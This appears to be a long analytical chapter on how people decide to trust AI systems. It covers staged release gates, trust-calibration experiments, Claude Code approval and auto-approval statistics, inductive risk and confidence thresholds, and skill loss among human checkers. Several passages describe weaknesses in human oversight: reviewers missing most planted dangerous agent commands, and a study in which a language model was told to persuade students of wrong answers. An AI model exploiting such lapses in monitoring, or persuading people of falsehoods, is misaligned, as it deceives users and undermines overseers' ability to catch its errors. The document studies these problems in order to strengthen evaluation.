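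One option is a minimum testing period before internal use. Anthropic has adopted a narrower rule. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it in research on more capable successors. The rule doesn't restrict other internal uses. Fourteen days is ten business days, half of what AEF-1 describes as often necessary. Waiting also makes a model safer only if someone uses the time to test it. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and would wait longer if its safeguards weren't ready.

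A company that waits alone may lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI has therefore proposed shared thresholds where every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary, the proposal leaves open where the threshold lies and what counts as passing. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* adds that the company wants international standards to define good evidence. Without them, each developer could decide for itself what evidence is good enough.

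### Gradual release or assurance first

The case for releasing a model gradually is that some failures appear only in use. When OpenAI gave a limited number of employees a model built for long tasks, they ran into failures that the company's existing tests had missed. Running more of those tests would probably not have found them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company withdrew access, designed new tests around the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. But delaying release also keeps the model from people who would use it well, including those who repair the security flaws it can find.

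The case for requiring assurance first is that keeping a stage small may not limit the harm. Nine self-driving test cars can injure only a limited number of people, but a model that can break into other companies' systems may cause serious harm even without outside users. Restricting access to the model helps prevent misuse, but does little to prevent harm the model causes on its own.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release unless the company also delays development and internal use. A company that delays only the release can keep using the model to build a stronger one, while everyone outside judges the risks based on older models.

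Both arguments are right, but about different failures. Gradual release is a good way to find out whether a model gives poor advice or deletes the wrong file, provided that users can report the mistake and someone can undo it. If the failure is an attack on a stranger's computer network, even the first one may do too much harm, so the developer should have strong evidence about containment and safeguards before it starts. OpenAI made roughly this distinction when it released most of Astra widely but limited its advanced cyber functions to a few testers. But OpenAI decided this itself, and Hugging Face had no say in the test that went wrong. When a failure could seriously harm outsiders, someone who doesn't work for the developer should be able to refuse permission.

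## How people's trust grows with experience, and how it departs from the evidence

The person who decides whether a system passes a gate has usually watched it pass earlier ones. That experience changes how much they trust the system, and their trust may rise or fall by more than the results justify. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See describe poorly calibrated trust as over-trust when it exceeds a system's real capabilities and as distrust, or under-trust, when it falls short of them.

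Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little both cause harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

Trust can be right on average and still be a poor guide. Lee and See say it has low resolution if large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A doctor with this problem would trust software that misses one urgent X-ray in 50 almost as much as software that misses one in 1,000. Trust should also be specific. She should rely on the software less for bedside images if those are the ones it tends to miss.

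### After a success or a failure

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could leave two pumps and a heater on automatic or control them by hand. Participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one, and a pump failed on trials 26 and 40 (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021, *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*). Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

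Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effect of a fault on trust lasted beyond the next success and spread over several trials. Lee also found that people weighed their trust in the automatic controls against their confidence in running the plant by hand. A model that combined the two with each person's general leanings explained 61% to 87% of the variation in how much people used the automatic controls.

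Two faults are too few to show how people respond to a system that often makes mistakes. Yang and colleagues gave 75 people 40 trials of picking out pictures they had seen earlier. In each trial, participants chose a picture, saw an automated aid's recommendation and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

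| Participant's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure moved trust roughly three times as much as a success. Researchers call this a negativity bias, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Under the Beta updating described earlier, an evaluator who thought the aid was right 75% of the time would also lower her estimate three times as much after a failure as she would raise it after a success. The comparison is rough because a trust rating is not a probability. However, she should react less strongly to a new result after thousands of successes than after ten.

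Other differences in the table are harder to defend. Trust in the aid fell 5.0 points when a wrong recommendation led someone to give up a correct answer, but only 3.7 when the person ignored it. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. In the hospital, a collapsed lung that the software misses is equally strong evidence about its miss rate whether or not a radiologist catches it.

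Even so, participants ended up trusting the more accurate aids more. Average trust ratings after the last trial were 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the one that was right 80% of the time and 82 for the one that was right 90% of the time.

The order of successes and failures can matter too. In Lee and Moray's model, each trust rating depends on the previous rating as well as on the plant's output and any fault, so the effect of old faults can fade. If 80% of a fault's effect carried over from each trial to the next, a third would remain after five trials and a tenth after ten. If two systems each fail twice in 50 trials, system A at the start and system B at the end, someone whose trust behaves this way will finish with much more trust in system A.

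The order of a system's results doesn't help an evaluator judge its reliability unless the system has changed. Recent results do deserve more weight after a vendor update. But even without an update, a hospital committee that meets the week after a miss may refuse software that it would have accepted two months later on almost the same record.

### Mistakes that people see and mistakes that they don't

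Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided using it, even when it forecast better than the human alternative. They called this form of under-trust "algorithm aversion". *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that users may want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for mistakes. Researchers have tried to reduce the aversion by letting people adjust the algorithm's output.

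Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found the opposite failure among radiologists, who followed wrong suggestions from an AI system when reading mammograms. The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst's participants knew the algorithm had made mistakes, while a radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion usually doesn't know it is wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this knowledge matters. Students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often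 it persuaded the student.

| Experiment | Final question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Model always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | One the student had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
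| 3 | One the student had right and was sure about | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers relied less on a model that had been wrong. Among students who didn't learn them, four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on reliance, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. After the second experiment, students rated the model that was always wrong as less accurate than the one that was always right, but their doubts didn't change what they did in the final conversation.

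The older pattern therefore holds only in part. Trust still falls after failures that people know about, but people often don't learn when a language model has failed because, as Jones and colleagues point out, they tend to ask about things they don't already know. In the earlier studies, Lee and Moray's operators could see a pump fail, and Yang's participants learned the answer after every trial.

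These results show little algorithm aversion. Students who had just learned that the model was wrong four times in a row still accepted its fifth answer 61% of the time if they were unsure of their own. In a fourth experiment, language models persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. This may be partly because language models can give reasons for their answers. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students, compared with 17% for a one-line hint that gave no reasons.

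Students also relied on the model before it had built a good record. In the first experiment, when students first disagreed with a model that would go on to be right every time, they went with the model's answer in 80% of cases. Staged testing assumes that trust starts low and grows as the system proves itself, but users may trust a system from the first day.

The participants were psychology students who had five short conversations with GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn, which was instructed to persuade them. An assistant meant to help may give more signs of its uncertainty. But the result without feedback doesn't depend on the model being unusually clever, and newer models are probably no worse at arguing.

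### Checking less as errors become rare

Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and Lee found that operators checked untrusted controls more often. This makes sense up to a point. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a careful check takes ten seconds, a reviewer will spend nearly three hours for each dangerous one she finds. That time may be worth spending if a command could delete a patient database, but not if the worst outcome is a lost draft.

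Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people review these requests. A research company gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

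The testers worked in an artificial environment, so they had less to lose than someone working on her own project. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who got through more than 50 requests may have clicked through quickly from the start. Anthropic also published the study to support a product change that replaces most human approvals with an automated check. But the overall catch rate is so low that real users could do several times better and still miss most dangerous commands.

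In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. They aren't necessarily being careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do think about a question when it seems worthwhile.

Less checking can also make a system look better than it is, as weaker monitoring could have done for Astra. If an agent proposes 100 dangerous commands a month and the share that users catch falls from 17% to 5%, they will notice 17 in the first month and five in the second. Users who trust the agent more because of this drop will check even less in the third month.

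### What Claude Code users do with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures from real use. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which Claude acts without asking first. By 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude, from when it starts until it stops.)

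Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in auto-approval as trust building steadily. It thinks experienced users have shifted from approving every action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but several other things could produce the same numbers.

People who stay may differ from people who leave. Say 20 of 100 new users always use auto-approval and the other 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 stay but only 20 of the 80 do, the share using auto-approval rises from 20% to 43%, although nobody has changed their mind. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was running about five a day. Such people are unlikely to be typical of everyone who tried the product. Anthropic could test this explanation by following the same users over time and comparing, at the same number of sessions, those who later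 left with those who stayed.

The product also improved while users were gaining experience. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over that period, and success rates rose. A user's 700th session was therefore often with a better system than their tenth, so some of the extra reliance may have been justified. Anthropic argues that newer models are not the whole explanation, because the longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each release. But that evidence is about how long Claude works, and auto-approval could have followed a different pattern.

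Anthropic acknowledges that some of the 20 percentage points may come from users discovering a setting they would have chosen on the first day, since manual approval was the default. Its August figures suggest that many users simply want fewer prompts. By then, 62% had either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer.

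The rise in interruptions has other explanations. A user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, because Claude already stops for each approval. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In about 32% of them, the user supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Claude classified the reasons, so these shares are approximate.

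The figures show that experienced users' sessions involve less approval in advance, but not whether these users' reliance on Claude is calibrated, because Anthropic did not report how often Claude made serious mistakes for the users who had stopped approving its actions. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Reliance and performance rose together in this case, though Claude judged which tasks succeeded and the staff know the product unusually well.

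### From users to professional evaluators

Evaluators have a large advantage over these users because they often know the right answer. The hospital's physicist can compare every flag with a radiologist's reading, so she is like the students who got feedback.

Much of an evaluator's work offers no such check. She may read the log of an agent's actions, judge a developer's argument that its safeguards are adequate, or decide whether a strange result was caused by a fault in the test. A confident explanation could sway her in these tasks, as it did the students. The radiologist who establishes the right answers in a silent trial may also grow less careful after 2,000 cases without a miss, even though the hospital especially needs her to notice one at that point.

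Knowledge of the subject should help people judge when to trust a model. In their first conversation, on questions they felt sure about, Jones's students gave in to the model 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it did not. But expertise is only partial protection, as shown by the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions.

None of these studies followed professional evaluators through a series of gates, so they don't show whether a committee that has approved five versions of a model reads the sixth report less carefully, or whether an outside evaluator becomes more lenient after years of working with one developer. Anthropic's testers were professionals, but they were doing coding work and didn't know that the research company was recording their approvals. People whose job is to find faults might do much better.

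Researchers could easily test whether a developer's past success makes evaluators less careful. They could give experienced evaluators the same safety report, with one weak piece of evidence in it, tell half of them that the developer's last five models had passed, and check whether that half overlooked the weakness more often.

### Keeping trust in line with the results

An evaluation team can record its predictions and set its criteria before a test, and it can plant errors for its reviewers to find. None of the experiments tested these practices on people who evaluate AI, so the case for them rests mainly on what the experiments suggest about people in general.

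A written prediction guards against hindsight bias, which Yang and colleagues describe as the tendency to think an outcome was more likely once it has happened. Before each stage, the physicist could write down how many misses she expects and how sure she is. If the software then does worse, she can't tell herself she expected it and leave her confidence unchanged.

Predictions can also reveal overconfidence, but only if there are enough of them. An evaluator who says she is 90% sure of each prediction, but is right only 70% of the time, still has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. Gate decisions are too rare for this, so evaluators should also predict smaller results, such as the miss rate for each kind of image or the number of tasks an agent will finish without correction.

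Planted errors measure something that no count of successes can, which is how many failures the reviewers would notice. If they notice a share d of all failures, n cases without a noticed failure support, with 95% confidence, a limit of about

3 / (n × d)

If reviewers catch every failure, 3,000 such cases support a failure rate below one in 1,000. If they catch only 13.6% of failures, as Anthropic's testers did, the same cases only support a rate below one in 136.

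To estimate d, the hospital could take 40 old X-rays with urgent findings, mark them as unflagged and mix them into the images the radiologist checks. If she finds 30, her catch rate is about 75%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 86%. The director might cautiously use 60%, which gives a limit of one in 600. Telling the radiologist afterwards which ones she missed would also give her the feedback that half of Jones's students lacked.

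The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are about as hard to notice as real ones. Anthropic's dangerous command was meant to be obvious, so people would probably catch fewer subtle commands. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, much as a model may learn to recognise a test. The hospital also has to leave planted errors out of the software's record, or the radiologist may distrust the software for mistakes it didn't make.

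The hospital should write the criteria for its last stage before the first stage begins, because a run of successes can make the team more lenient. The criteria should count every miss, whether or not a patient was harmed, so that the team doesn't judge the software less strictly when a patient escapes harm by luck.

Fixed criteria can't cover every kind of failure, because nobody can list them all beforehand. If the software starts to flag the wrong patient's images, the committee should be free to stop the trial even though the plan didn't include that failure. It should have less freedom to relax a criterion the software has just failed. Under one workable rule, the committee may add a reason to stop at any time, but may relax a criterion only for a new trial with new cases.

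## How much confidence a high-stakes decision requires

A hospital that writes its criteria in advance still has to decide how strict to make them. Evaluators often ask for 95% confidence, but that figure is a convention. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. He argues that choosing a level is partly an ethical judgement, because it depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

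### Vaccine for a child or for a monkey

Rudner's argument runs in four steps:

- Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
- Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
- A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
- How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.

The philosopher Richard Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements while doing science, not only when choosing what to study. Someone checking a drug for a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

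Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave other people to act on it. Suppose a test makes it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis, one of them gets the wrong advice. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was safe enough for monkeys.

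Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 94% has still accepted the hypothesis that the evidence makes the probability 94%. Jeffrey answers that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either. But he counts Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admits that they may be fatal to it.

The hospital's physicist can partly meet Jeffrey's ideal. She can report that her confidence in the X-ray software levels off at 94% or 98.8%, depending on how likely she initially thought a hidden fault was, and let the medical director decide how much confidence to require.

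### Judgements that come before the probability

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Douglas argues that scientists can't leave all such judgements to the people who use their results. Scientists also risk error when they choose a method, classify data and interpret what they find. Decision-makers seldom hear about those choices, so they can't weigh the consequences.

One of her examples is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists have since examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists assembled by a contractor for the paper industry couldn't readily agree, so they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading. If pathologists call every borderline growth harmless, dioxin may look too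 safe and regulators may protect the public too little, but calling them all cancerous may impose needless costs on industry.

Hiding which rats had received dioxin wouldn't have been enough, because most of the borderline growths were in rats on the two higher doses, and those livers showed other signs of poisoning that a pathologist would recognise.

The radiologist who decides the right answers for the hospital's trial has the same problem. Say there are 3,000 clearly urgent images and 40 borderline ones, and the software flags all of them except six of the borderline ones. If she classes all 40 as urgent, the software has missed six of 3,040 urgent cases, about twice the hospital's limit. If she classes them as routine, it has missed none of 3,000 and passes. The physicist should report both results, because a director who sees only the second can't tell that the pass depended on 40 judgement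 calls.

### Calculating the threshold

Jeffrey uses a standard rule of choosing the action with the higher expected value. Suppose someone thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. She should try the ice if a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, but stay off if it would be more than four times as bad.

The same rule gives the confidence that a director needs. Let q be the probability that a system is reliable. Let B be the net gain from relying on it if it is reliable, and L the net loss from relying on it if it isn't. Relying on the system is worthwhile when

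q × B − (1 − q) × L > 0

which is the same as

q > L / (L + B)

| Loss if the system is bad, as a multiple of the gain if it is good | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

An evaluator who always requires a 95% probability that a system is good is treating every bad system as 19 times as harmful as a good one is useful. That standard is too strict for some decisions and far too lax for others. The physicist's tests can't raise her confidence above 94%, so they justify relying on the software only if the harm it would do if bad is less than 16 times the benefit it would bring if good.

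L and B both depend on what the hospital would do without the software. Suppose that each year reliable software would save four patients from serious harm by bringing their X-rays forward, and unreliable software would harm 36 by leaving theirs at the bottom of the list. The director then needs 90% confidence that the software is reliable. If a radiologist also looks through the unflagged images every two hours, unreliable software might harm only four patients, and 50% confidence would be enough. Early stages of testing can likewise go ahead on weaker evidence because they limit the harm a bad system can do.

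Dividing systems into good and bad can hide the most important possibility, a small chance of severe harm. Say the software is either good (saving four patients a year), slightly substandard (harming one) or dangerous (harming 200). If the probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1%, the hospital can expect to save about 1.5 patients a year by using it. If they are 90%, 8% and 2%, it can expect to harm about half a patient a year. The software is equally likely to be good in both cases, but the director should install it only in the first.

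The confidence an evaluator should require also depends on whose gains and losses she counts. A vendor that counted its own sales as the gain and its legal costs as the loss would settle for less confidence than the patients would.

### Irreversible harm and the cost of waiting

The director can usually postpone the decision and gather more evidence. Suppose that a further trial would settle whether the software is reliable, but the hospital would lose a share c of the software's benefit while it waited. Suppose also that if the hospital relied on bad software now, staff would notice and switch it off after a share r of the total harm. Compared with waiting, relying on the software now gains cB if it is good and loses rL if it is bad. The director should therefore go ahead now only if

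q > rL / (rL + cB)

When L is nine times B, 90% confidence would be enough if she had to decide once and for all. Suppose instead that she can wait, but waiting would lose a tenth of the benefit. She then needs 98.9% confidence to go ahead now if the harm is irreversible (r = 1), 90% if staff would stop the software after a tenth of the harm, and 47% if they would stop it after a hundredth. Some patients would still be harmed before staff stopped it, so a threshold this low is acceptable only if the hospital could defend the harm to each of them.

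Waiting is worth less if the trial might not settle the question. The physicist would learn almost nothing from more tests of the kind that left her 94% confident, and patients would go without good software in the meantime. Before agreeing to a delay, the director should ask what result could change her mind.

The calculation is much less helpful when the possible loss is enormous. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was enough. If L is a billion times B, the threshold allows a doubt of about one in a billion, and few people could justify a probability that precise.

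An alternative is the minimax rule, which ignores probabilities and chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Jeffrey considers it far too pessimistic as a general policy. A hospital that followed it might never install any software, however good the evidence. But he accepts that maximum caution is sometimes right, and says we lack an account of when. It seems most reasonable when the harm would be vast and irreversible, nobody can defend a probability for it, and refusing the system would do little harm. If refusing could also end in disaster, the minimax rule may not lead to refusal.

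### Relying on a system that nobody can explain

Suppose the X-ray software has an excellent record, but nobody can say why it flags one image and not another. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, call a process opaque to someone who can't inspect all the steps that would justify its result. Most scientific computing is opaque to everyone in this sense, because it has too many steps for a person to follow.

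They argue that people can still be justified in believing the results if the process is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used an espresso machine as an example. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine is no reason to expect another.

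Durán and Formanek also want reasons to believe that the process is reliable, and they describe four ways to find them. Researchers can check a program against its mathematical model and against observations, see whether differently built models agree, examine its history of successes and failures, and consult experts. Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion weak on its own. They were writing about computer simulations, which often start from an established theory. The physicist has no equations for a collapsed lung to check the X-ray software against, so the case for trusting it depends more heavily on its results. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) nevertheless defends the same approach for algorithms more generally.

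It is hard to say which process has to be reliable. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. She is using her eyesight, identifying a tree by its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window glass. These kinds of process differ greatly in reliability, and Conee and Feldman argue that no principled rule determines which one has to be reliable.

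The X-ray software raises the same problem. If it misses 9.5% of urgent bedside images and no others, and bedside images make up 1% of urgent cases, it misses fewer than one urgent case in 1,000. A doctor looking at an unflagged bedside image could say that the software catches 99.9% of all urgent cases or 90.5% of urgent bedside cases. The hospital can partly avoid the philosophical dispute by choosing the rate that fits its decision. The overall rate is the right one for deciding whether to install the software, and the bedside rate is better for deciding whether to trust it about this patient. But the hospital will only know the bedside rate if someone thought to separate out those images, which is difficult when nobody knows what the software responds to.

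That is a good argument for interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to see how they reach an output. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* recounts a well-known case in which a program told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Tests on similar photographs could have missed this, but anyone able to read the program's rule would have seen it. Durán also quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who complains that when a deep-learning system fails, its users can't tell whether to blame the program, the method or a change in the environment.

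Suppose a model is interpretable, and reading its rules would expose four in five hidden faults. If the physicist read them and found no faults, her tests could justify relying on the model even if L were up to 80 times B, instead of 16 times.

Evaluators can understand a model's rule without knowing how often it is wrong. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a paper on medical AI argues that transparency can help build trust but isn't sufficient reason to rely on an opaque system. If an interpretable model misses three urgent cases in 1,000 and an opaque model misses one in 2,000, a hospital that insists on the first will harm more patients. An interpretable model is the better choice when the two perform about equally well, or when the tests can't cover the conditions of use.

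The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different objection. He thinks that if a face-recognition program with an excellent record of identifying suspects makes one outrageous mistake, that can be reason enough to stop regarding it as reliable, even though the mistake barely changes its error rate. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the grounds for thinking a program reliable is inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, Ariane 5 exploded about 37 seconds after launch because engineers had reused guidance software with a good flight record on Ariane 4 without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

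L should account for the harm an error does, and changing q for the same reason would count that harm twice. But Humphreys is right that a bizarre error can also lower q. If the software fails to flag an X-ray that any medical student would call urgent, the physicist has learned of a kind of fault that her tests didn't cover.

### Errors that leave no trace

Relying on a system's decisions can hide its mistakes. Suppose the hospital's follow-up agent decides that 1,000 patients don't need a CT scan, and ten of them have a tumour. If three of the ten come back with symptoms within a year, the records show three misses instead of ten. The hospital could scan 100 of the 1,000 at random, and would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the tumours. This costs money and exposes healthy people to radiation, but without some check of this kind, the records will make the agent look more accurate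 than it is.

Srivastava and Sah (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that most organisations don't collect the data they would need to judge an AI system's effect. By the time someone asks whether a failure would have happened without the system, the evidence can no longer be recovered.

Srivastava and Sah compare two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model. Both find that it is 94% accurate on their own patients. Hospital A introduced the model in random order, so it can compare patients treated with and without it. It also records when clinicians overrule the model, monitors changes in its performance and keeps records that an outsider could check. At Hospital B, clinicians use the model when they find it helpful, and nobody records when they disagree with it. Srivastava and Sah conclude that only Hospital A can defend a high-confidence decision to use the model.

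Srivastava and Sah are right that the same accuracy can justify different decisions, but they don't mention the result of Hospital A's comparison. If patients did no better with the model, Hospital A would have good evidence for switching it off. They also expect that new evidence agreeing with the old will never reduce confidence. This is too strong, since a very long run of perfect results can be a sign that the tests wouldn't catch a failure.

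Srivastava and Sah recommend setting the required confidence in advance, based on the stakes and on which errors would be worse. If an organisation doesn't reach that level, it can collect more evidence, postpone the decision or add safeguards. Hospital B can't recover last year's disagreements, but it can start recording them now and switch the model off in randomly chosen weeks. It could also use Hospital A's results, as far as it can show that its patients and staff are similar.

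### Loss of the skill to check

The safeguard is often a person, whose skill may decline once the system does most of the work. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to help find polyps. Among procedures performed without AI, they compared those from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

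Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 unassisted colonoscopies (22.4%). The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop is worryingly large, but the study can't show that AI caused it. Nobody assigned the doctors or the periods at random, so the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the difference. The Hospitalist reports that the drop was greater in centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected, but centres that start unusually high tend to fall back anyway. The Decoder notes that the study covered only one AI system. Even if AI caused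 the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill, and they might then recover quickly.

A loss of skill matters less if the AI more than makes up for it. Randomised trials suggested that AI helps doctors find more adenomas during colonoscopy, but *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that more recent studies of ordinary practice have questioned the benefit. The loss matters most if doctors have to work without the AI during an outage or are supposed to catch its mistakes.

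It can also make an earlier decision out of date. Suppose L was nine times B when the hospital installed the X-ray software, because radiologists caught 80% of its misses in time to prevent harm. If they later catch only 60%, twice as many misses do harm. L is then 18 times B, and the confidence needed rises from 90% to 94.7%, although the software hasn't changed. The Decoder reports that experts recommend monitoring doctors' performance and having them practise regularly without AI. The hospital could use the results to update its estimate of L.

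### The same mistake in many hospitals

Suppose 100 hospitals each buy X-ray software from a different vendor, and each product has an independent 5% chance of a serious hidden fault. About five hospitals will probably have a faulty product. If all 100 buy the same product, there is a 95% chance that none has the fault and a 5% chance that they all do. The expected number of faulty installations is five either way, but using a single product can be more harmful. If five hospitals have to switch off their software, their neighbours can take some of the urgent cases, but they can't if all 100 have to switch it off.

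A health service that chooses one product for everyone may need more confidence than a single hospital would. If 100 hospitals together gain 100 times as much from good software as one hospital would, but lose 300 times as much from bad software, a 90% confidence threshold for one hospital becomes 96.4% for the service.

Shared software also weakens second opinions. If two products each miss one urgent case in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss about one urgent case in a million. But if a patient takes the same image to a second hospital that uses the same software, the second result will repeat the first.

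On the other hand, hospitals that share a product can pool their evidence. At four urgent cases a day, one hospital needs two years to collect 2,995 cases, but 100 hospitals need only about a week. If they find a fault, one repair can fix it everywhere. A health service could keep much of this advantage by giving most hospitals one product and a few hospitals another. Patients could then get a second opinion from different software, and evaluators could compare the main product with another, provided the two vendors hadn't trained their models on the same images.
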